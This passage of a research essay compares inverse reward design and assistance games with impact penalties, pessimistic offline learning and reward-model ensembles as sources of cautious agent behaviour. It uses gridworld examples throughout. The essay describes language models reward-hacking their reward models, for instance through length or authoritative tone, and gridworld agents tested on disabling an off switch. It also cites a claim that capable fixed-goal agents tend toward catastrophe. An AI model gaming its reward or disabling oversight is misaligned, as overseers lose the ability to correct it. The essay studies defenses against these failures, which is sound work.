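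More revisions don't necessarily solve the problem. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. They could check whether their weights gave more reward to the landings that an expert preferred, but they couldn't train a lander and watch it. Six of them also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. The five without the score changed their weights 50 times on average, and their landers touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. Those with the score averaged 44 changes, and their landers succeeded 63% of the time. The groups were small (p = 0.042), but even with help, people who revised their weights dozens of times often ended up with a poor reward function.

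Language models now write many reward functions too. In a system called Eureka, a model writes several functions and a simulated robot trains with each. The system keeps the function with the best benchmark score and asks the model to improve it. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) gives an example in which the model wrote eight functions for a robot arm that had to press a button. The arm's success rate ranged from 0% to 89%, depending on the function.

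Choosing the winner this way resembles Assumption 1 with a very high β, except that the benchmark score replaces what people want, and the two can differ a lot. When a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. A robot trained to scratch a patient's itch also scored well but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. If a robot used inverse reward design on these functions and treated the score as the true reward, it would become more certain of the benchmark's goals, including their flaws.

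### When the model of the designer is wrong

These problems matter less when lava never appears in training and has its own feature. Any model in which Alice's choice depends only on her robot's training behavior then leaves the robot's probabilities for lava's reward unchanged, so a worst-case planner with a large enough sample will still go around the lava. Evidence about how people write rewards is therefore of little use for predicting whether a robot will avoid completely unfamiliar terrain. This evidence is more useful when the robot receives terrain as a list of numbers, as in the harder Lavaland conditions, because the weights it infers for dirt and grass then also affect its estimate for lava.

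The model of the designer matters much more once lava has appeared in training. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about what a person could have chosen. For example, a shopper may buy a product in flashy packaging because she has no real chance to judge a cheaper one. A robot that doesn't know this concludes that she likes flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot learns the opposite of what she wants.

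A similar mistake could make Alice's robot drive into lava. Suppose her software lets her set the weight for grass but fixes the weight for lava at 0. On her training map, the robot can cross either three dirt cells or one dirt cell and one lava cell. It crosses the lava whatever weight she sets for grass, so her choice gives no evidence about lava, and the probability that lava's true weight is −10 should remain one third. But if the robot assumes she could have picked any of the six reward functions in the earlier example, it treats the crossing as something she allowed, and that probability falls to about 0.0003. A sample of ten functions would then almost never include −10, so even the worst-case planner would cross lava on a new map.

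*Human irrationality* (2021) compares robots that have a correct model of a person's mistakes with robots that use the standard model, which has the same form as Assumption 1. Applying the standard model to people who behave differently did far more damage than the irrational behavior itself. In one example, a shortsighted person heads for a nearby reward because she can't see a better one farther away. A robot using the standard model infers that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one. Booth and colleagues' experts were shortsighted in a related way when they ranked states one by one.

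In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) prove that small but carefully constructed biases in a person's behavior can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward if the model of the person leaves them out. They also show that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. If those assumptions hold for reward designers, modeling them more accurately should improve inference, even if the model is never perfect.

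The robot can also be wrong about the form of the true reward. In one of Mindermann and colleagues' simulations, the true reward depended on interactions between features, but the robot considered only weighted sums of individual features. It became nearly certain of its estimate but still had high regret in new environments. Planning for the worst case wouldn't help much there, because nearly all the reward functions in the robot's sample would share the same error.

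## Other methods that produce the same caution

Several research groups have built cautious agents that don't model how designers write rewards, so these agents can't go wrong by modeling Alice incorrectly. If they would also avoid the lava, then avoiding it gives little reason to prefer the assistance-game framework to the ideas behind these agents.

### Penalties for changing the world

One approach keeps the written reward function and subtracts a penalty when the robot disturbs its surroundings. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give the general form as

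R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

where R_spec is the reward function the designer wrote and b is the baseline, the state the world would be in if the robot followed some default policy. The function d measures how far the actual state s is from the baseline, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. People have mostly arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a penalty on large changes is a rough substitute for a list of everything the robot should leave alone.

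Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure a change by what the robot can no longer do. Relative reachability is

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

where the sum runs over all N states x. In the simplest version, R(s, x) is 1 if the robot can get from s to x and 0 if it can't, so d is the share of all states that the robot could have reached from the baseline but can't reach now.

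Suppose a vase stands on the direct route to Alice's target. Going straight takes four dirt cells and breaks the vase, while going around takes six. Alice's function ignores vases, so a robot that follows it literally gains 2 points by breaking the vase. The vase is whole in half of all possible states, and breaking it makes them all unreachable, so d is 0.5. With λ above 4, the robot goes around. With λ = 5, it would still break eggs to make an omelette worth 50 points.

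In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld tests, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays. A slightly longer route pushes it to the right, and the robot can push it back later. On a scale where 0 means pushing the box into the corner and 1 is the best possible performance, a robot without a penalty scored 0 and a robot with relative reachability scored nearly 1. A robot with a simpler penalty, based only on whether it could return to the baseline state, also scored 0. After pushing the box back from the right, the robot is on the wrong side of the box and can't return to the exact baseline state, so the simpler penalty treats both pushes as equally bad.

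A method like relative reachability, which penalizes losing access to states, does not keep Alice's robot out of the lava if the robot can drive across and come back. The robot loses access to no states, so it incurs no penalty and takes the shortcut. If lava destroyed robots, the robot would lose access to almost every state and incur nearly the maximum penalty. Hadfield-Menell drew the same distinction on AXRP, saying that such a method would avoid lava if something about the transition rule made lava bad, but not if the designer had merely left lava out of the objective.

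Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, consider goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the robot some auxiliary reward functions and penalizes actions that change how well it could pursue them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the robot could earn under auxiliary function i if it took action a in state s, with later rewards discounted, and ∅ means doing nothing. The robot divides the penalty by the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), multiplies the result by λ and subtracts it from the reward for the action. In the experiments, reaching the goal ended the run and all further auxiliary reward, so the divided penalty was 1. At the default λ of 0.67, reaching a goal with a reward of 1 therefore earned the robot only 0.33, and when λ was above 1, the robot never went to the goal.

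Five random auxiliary functions were enough to make the robot cautious. Turner and colleagues attribute this to overlap between goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, probably including the designer's true goal, so a robot that protects its ability to pursue arbitrary goals often protects its ability to pursue the right one too.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" tests the method in five small gridworlds, each with a different behavior to avoid, such as bumping into a person or disabling an off switch. Attainable utility preservation got the best outcome in all five, an earlier version of relative reachability in three, and an ordinary learner in two.

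Deference to an off switch is one of the framework's best-known predictions, but the robot in this test left the switch alone without any uncertainty about what people want. A robot that has been shut down can't pursue any goal, so disabling the switch greatly increases what it could achieve, and the penalty applies to increases as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues point out that this method, unlike the CIRL approach, doesn't require a correct model of human rewards.

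Designers still have to choose λ. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends attainable utility preservation by adjusting λ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

### Baselines and reference points

An impact penalty needs a baseline, much as the 2017 planner needs a reference point, and a poor choice of either can do harm. In another test by Krakovna and colleagues, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. A robot using relative reachability with the starting state as its baseline took the sushi off the belt to keep the person from eating it, because eating it is irreversible. The robot scored 0, while one with no penalty scored 0.8.

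The obvious alternative is to compare the world with what would have happened if the robot had never acted. In a test of this baseline, the robot earned 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Some versions of the robot collected the points and then put the vase back on the belt, because it would have broken if they had not acted.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which solves both problems but creates others. Lindner and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping and lets in wind that will knock over a vase. The robot receives the full penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it then closes it. Doing nothing can also be dangerous, such as when the robot is driving on a highway. Krakovna and colleagues note that if a car would crash without steering, the penalty won't stop the robot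 from spilling coffee in it, because the crash would have spilled the coffee anyway.

The reference point that worked best in 2017 was the robot's own behavior in training. A car that drove well in training would fall back on driving, and nobody would have to define inaction. However, any damage the robot did in training would also count as normal.

For example, suppose every training route broke one vase, and the robot took a route with six dirt cells. Suppose also that breaking a vase is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +7. On the map where a vase is in the way, going straight scores 2 points more than the training behavior, whichever value is correct. Going around scores +10, 0 or −7 relative to training, so its worst case is −7. The cautious robot therefore breaks the vase, while a robot using relative reachability with λ = 5 goes around it.

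### The missing comparison

Turner et al. and Krakovna et al. cite inverse reward design but did not run it in their gridworlds, even though Hadfield-Menell helped develop both inverse reward design and attainable utility preservation. Krakovna et al. say it helps in states that were absent from training, but not when the reward function was already wrong in the training states. Turner et al. mention it only briefly as earlier work on misspecified rewards.

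Hadfield-Menell suggested a way to connect inverse reward design with work on side effects on the AXRP podcast. When he sees a test for side effects, he often imagines that the designer wrote the reward for a simpler environment, in which the harmful action wasn't possible. Inverse reward design then defines a reasonable reward function as one that works well in the environment its designer had in mind.

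On this reading, researchers could give inverse reward design the same tests, and it might not do well. Suppose the designer wrote her reward for a room without the box that blocks the way to the goal. "Box in the corner" and "box to the right" are then both unfamiliar features. If each could be worth −10, 0 or +7, both routes have the same worst case apart from their length. The robot has no reason to prefer the push it can undo, so it takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner.

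### Staying within the data

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded runs. The agent can't try actions for itself, so it may badly overestimate the value of an action that the recordings rarely contain. Many algorithms guard against this by lowering the estimated value of such actions, an approach researchers call pessimism. PEVI, for example, subtracts an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data for that state.

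Suppose Alice's robot subtracts 10/√n for each cell it enters, where n is the number of visits to that cell in the recordings. If the recordings contain 10,000 visits to each dirt cell and 4 to the lava cell, it subtracts 0.1 for dirt and 5 for lava. Alice's reward function gives lava a reward of 0, so crossing scores −7.2 and the detour −6.6, and the robot takes the detour. With 100 visits to the lava, crossing would score −3.2 and the robot would cross. The robot always treats Alice's reward function as correct, and its caution depends entirely on how much data it has.

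In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) show that pessimism can produce good policies even when the rewards are wrong. They trained agents on recordings of a simulated hopping robot after replacing the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the negatives of the true rewards. The resulting policies often did much better than the policy that produced the recordings, and sometimes better than policies trained on the true rewards. They also kept the robot upright for longer. Similar effects appeared with five algorithms on dozens of datasets.

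Another experiment used a gridworld with a key worth +1 and lava worth −1. The agent learned the same policy with all three kinds of wrong reward, and that policy reached the key. An agent that copied the recorded behavior failed. Some recorded runs touched lava, but all of those stopped early. The agent assigned the lowest value to whatever might have come after a run stopped, so it preferred longer runs, and the longest ones ended at the key.

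Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent tends to stay within its data. The proof uses the fact that such an agent does well under a set of reward functions that match the given one on the data and differ elsewhere. Inverse reward design gets a similar set by reasoning about Alice, while the offline agent needs only the data. Syed and Schapire's "dead state" of 2007 was an earlier version of the same idea.

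This caution depends on the quality of the data. Li and colleagues warn that if the recordings favor behavior the user doesn't want, even the correct reward function may not lead to good behavior.

### Pessimism about whole worlds

Cohen and Hutter (2020) give a stronger theoretical result in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent considers many models of the world, including the rewards it might receive. It keeps the most probable models, enough to cover a chosen share of the total probability, and plans for the worst of them.

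Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 60% to lava being harmless, 37% to its being useful and 3% to its being deadly. If the agent has to consider enough possibilities to cover 95% of the total probability, it keeps only the first two and may cross the lava, but at 99% it keeps all three and goes around. The designer can decide how improbable a danger has to be before the agent ignores it, whereas the 2017 planner's caution depended on how many reward functions it happened to sample.

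Cohen and Hutter prove that if an agent is pessimistic enough and the models it considers meet certain assumptions, it will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, such as driving onto lava for the first time. The designer doesn't need to know which events are dangerous. This result comes closer than anything in the 2017 paper to establishing a general incentive to avoid the unfamiliar, although computing the agent's policy exactly is intractable.

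The agent can also hand a decision to a mentor, such as a person. It samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, estimates how well the mentor would do, and is likely to defer if that estimate is much higher than its own worst case. In Alice's example, it might imagine that lava is valuable and that the mentor would cross it, then compare that outcome with its own safe detour. The worst-case planner of 2017 had no incentive to ask, but this agent shows that a pessimistic agent can also defer if a separate rule decides when to ask. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as its mentor and almost never needs to ask. Cohen and Hutter build on Bayesian agents and robust planning, and they don't mention inverse reward design in their review of earlier work.

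### Language models

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that learns from people's choices between answers and then scores new ones. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how higher scores go with better answers at first. Strong optimization then moves the language model toward kinds of answer that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial qualities such as length or an authoritative tone can dominate the score. The standard training objective already includes a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, which keeps answers close to familiar ones.

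Another defense is to train several reward models and rely on their lower estimates. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer scores of 6, 6.5 and 7, and a strange answer scores of 12, 8 and 1. The strange answer has a higher average (7 versus 6.5) but a lower minimum (1 versus 6). As in the lava example, worst-case planning chooses the ordinary option when averaging would choose the strange one.

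Two studies from 2023 tested such ensembles. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, found that using these cautious scores to pick the best of many sampled answers nearly eliminated overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues, in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the reward models often made the same mistakes. The candidate rewards in inverse reward design can also share an error.

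More recent work has replaced the handful of reward models with a whole class of possible rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that a trusted reference policy visits. The agent then maximizes its reward under the worst function that fits this description. If the proxy has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 under the reference policy, this amounts to maximizing

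r · E[proxy] − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − E[proxy]²)

where E[proxy] is the average proxy reward under the new policy and χ² measures how much its visits to the various situations differ from the reference policy's.

For example, suppose the reference policy spends equal time in four situations, two with a proxy reward of +1 and two with −1, and r is 0.8. A policy that divides its time between the two good situations has a χ² of 1 and a worst case of 0.8. A policy that spends all its time in one of them has the same proxy reward, but its χ² is 3 and its worst case is about −0.05, slightly below the 0 that the reference policy earns. Its worst case is lower because the proxy might be wrong about the one situation it relies on.

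If the reference policy never visits a situation, the correlation puts no limit on how bad that situation could be, so the agent has an unlimited incentive to avoid it. The reference policy therefore plays much the same role as training behavior does in the 2017 planner. Liu and colleagues report that their method achieved better worst-case rewards in five environments than an earlier method, which relies on a single proxy and penalizes departures from the reference policy.

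Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, gives a reward less weight when several estimates of an action's value differ, or when the people scoring it disagree. In gridworld tests, this reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6%, and safety violations stayed near zero even with 30% noise in the scores. The other tests used simulated walking and hopping robots, and the human scorers were simulated too. The results don't show how the method would work on language models. The method also assumes that rewards are most likely to be wrong where uncertainty is high. If all the scorers had the same blind spot as Alice, they would agree with each other and their scores wouldn't reveal the error.

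Neither method comes from CIRL. Liu and colleagues start from a correlation and use techniques from robust optimization. Their method includes no human player and doesn't model how a designer picks a proxy. Singha cites the CIRL paper as related work, says that assistance games need strong assumptions about human rationality, and presents reward discounting as a different approach.

Some researchers would limit the agent's capabilities instead. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, while random behavior is safe. The paper proposes limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount, which can also produce valuable results. This requires neither inference about the true reward nor pessimism.

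Company policy on language models can also resemble inverse reward design. The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) that models should serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. The resemblance is not evidence that OpenAI took the idea from inverse reward design.

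### Two ways to read the agreement

Having several methods that lead to similar caution helps anyone who wants to build a cautious robot, because if one rests on a false assumption, such as Assumption 1, another may still work. The pattern also appears in settings as different as recorded robot runs and answers written by a language model, so it is unlikely to be peculiar to Lavaland.

Because other methods also produce avoidance of unfamiliar states, the avoidance is weaker evidence for any one theory. Suppose the avoidance has a probability of 0.9 under one theory and 0.3 under its only rival. Observing it then triples the odds in favor of the first theory. If the probability is 0.9 under both, the odds don't change. Avoidance of unfamiliar terrain is about as likely under pessimistic offline learning as under inverse reward design, so we can't use it to determine which of them is right.

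A defender of assistance games could reply that some of these methods are compatible with the framework. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* showed that keeping options open can be optimal in an assistance game where the human reveals the true reward later. Turner and colleagues likewise think of reward design as a repeated game in which designers correct the reward function after seeing what the agent does.

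This is a good argument for using the framework to compare methods, but it doesn't justify crediting the framework with the lava result. A robot that keeps its options open will cross lava if it can come back, while the 2017 robot will not. If a framework can accommodate both robots by changing the game, neither robot's behavior is strong evidence for it.

The agreement among these methods is also less independent than their number suggests, because most of them use pessimism and differ mainly in where they apply it. The 2017 robot applies it to terrain that Alice's training map didn't cover, an offline agent to actions with little data, and an ensemble to answers on which the reward models disagree.

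### Cases that would separate the theories

These differences lead to different predictions. In the table, inverse reward design uses worst-case planning with training behavior as its reference point, and relative reachability has λ = 5. The robot can always drive across lava and back. The last column is for a robot that follows CIRL's theorem about acting alone and plans for the average reward over the posterior from inverse reward design.

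| Situation | Inverse reward design, worst case | Relative reachability | Pessimism about data | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither Alice's training map nor the recorded runs contain lava | Goes around | Crosses | Goes around | Crosses |
| Every training route and every recorded run broke a vase | Breaks the vase | Goes around | Breaks the vase | Breaks the vase |
| Alice watched a simulated robot cross lava and kept its weight at 0, but the recorded runs contain none | Crosses | Crosses | Goes around | Crosses |
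| The recorded runs often cross lava safely, but Alice's training map had none | Goes around | Crosses | Crosses | Crosses |
| As in the first case, but the robot can ask Alice about the lava for 1 point | Goes around without asking | Crosses without asking | Goes around without asking | Asks |

The first two cases separate relative reachability from the two pessimistic methods but don't separate those two from each other. That requires a case where what Alice tested differs from what the robot has data about, because inverse reward design depends on her tests and an offline agent depends on its recordings. Li and colleagues observe that broader data can make an offline agent more sensitive to errors in its reward function. This happens in the fourth case, where the recordings remove the agent's uncertainty about what happens on lava, so it acts on a reward weight that Alice never thought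 about.

Researchers could run all of these cases in a gridworld as simple as Lavaland. If a robot went around the lava when only its recordings included lava, and crossed when only Alice's tests did, that would be good evidence that it was using what it knew about her tests. This result would favor inverse reward design over the other methods. It would not favor CIRL, because a robot that plans for the average reward crosses both times. In this table, the robot's question to Alice is the behavior that would favor the assistance-game framework.
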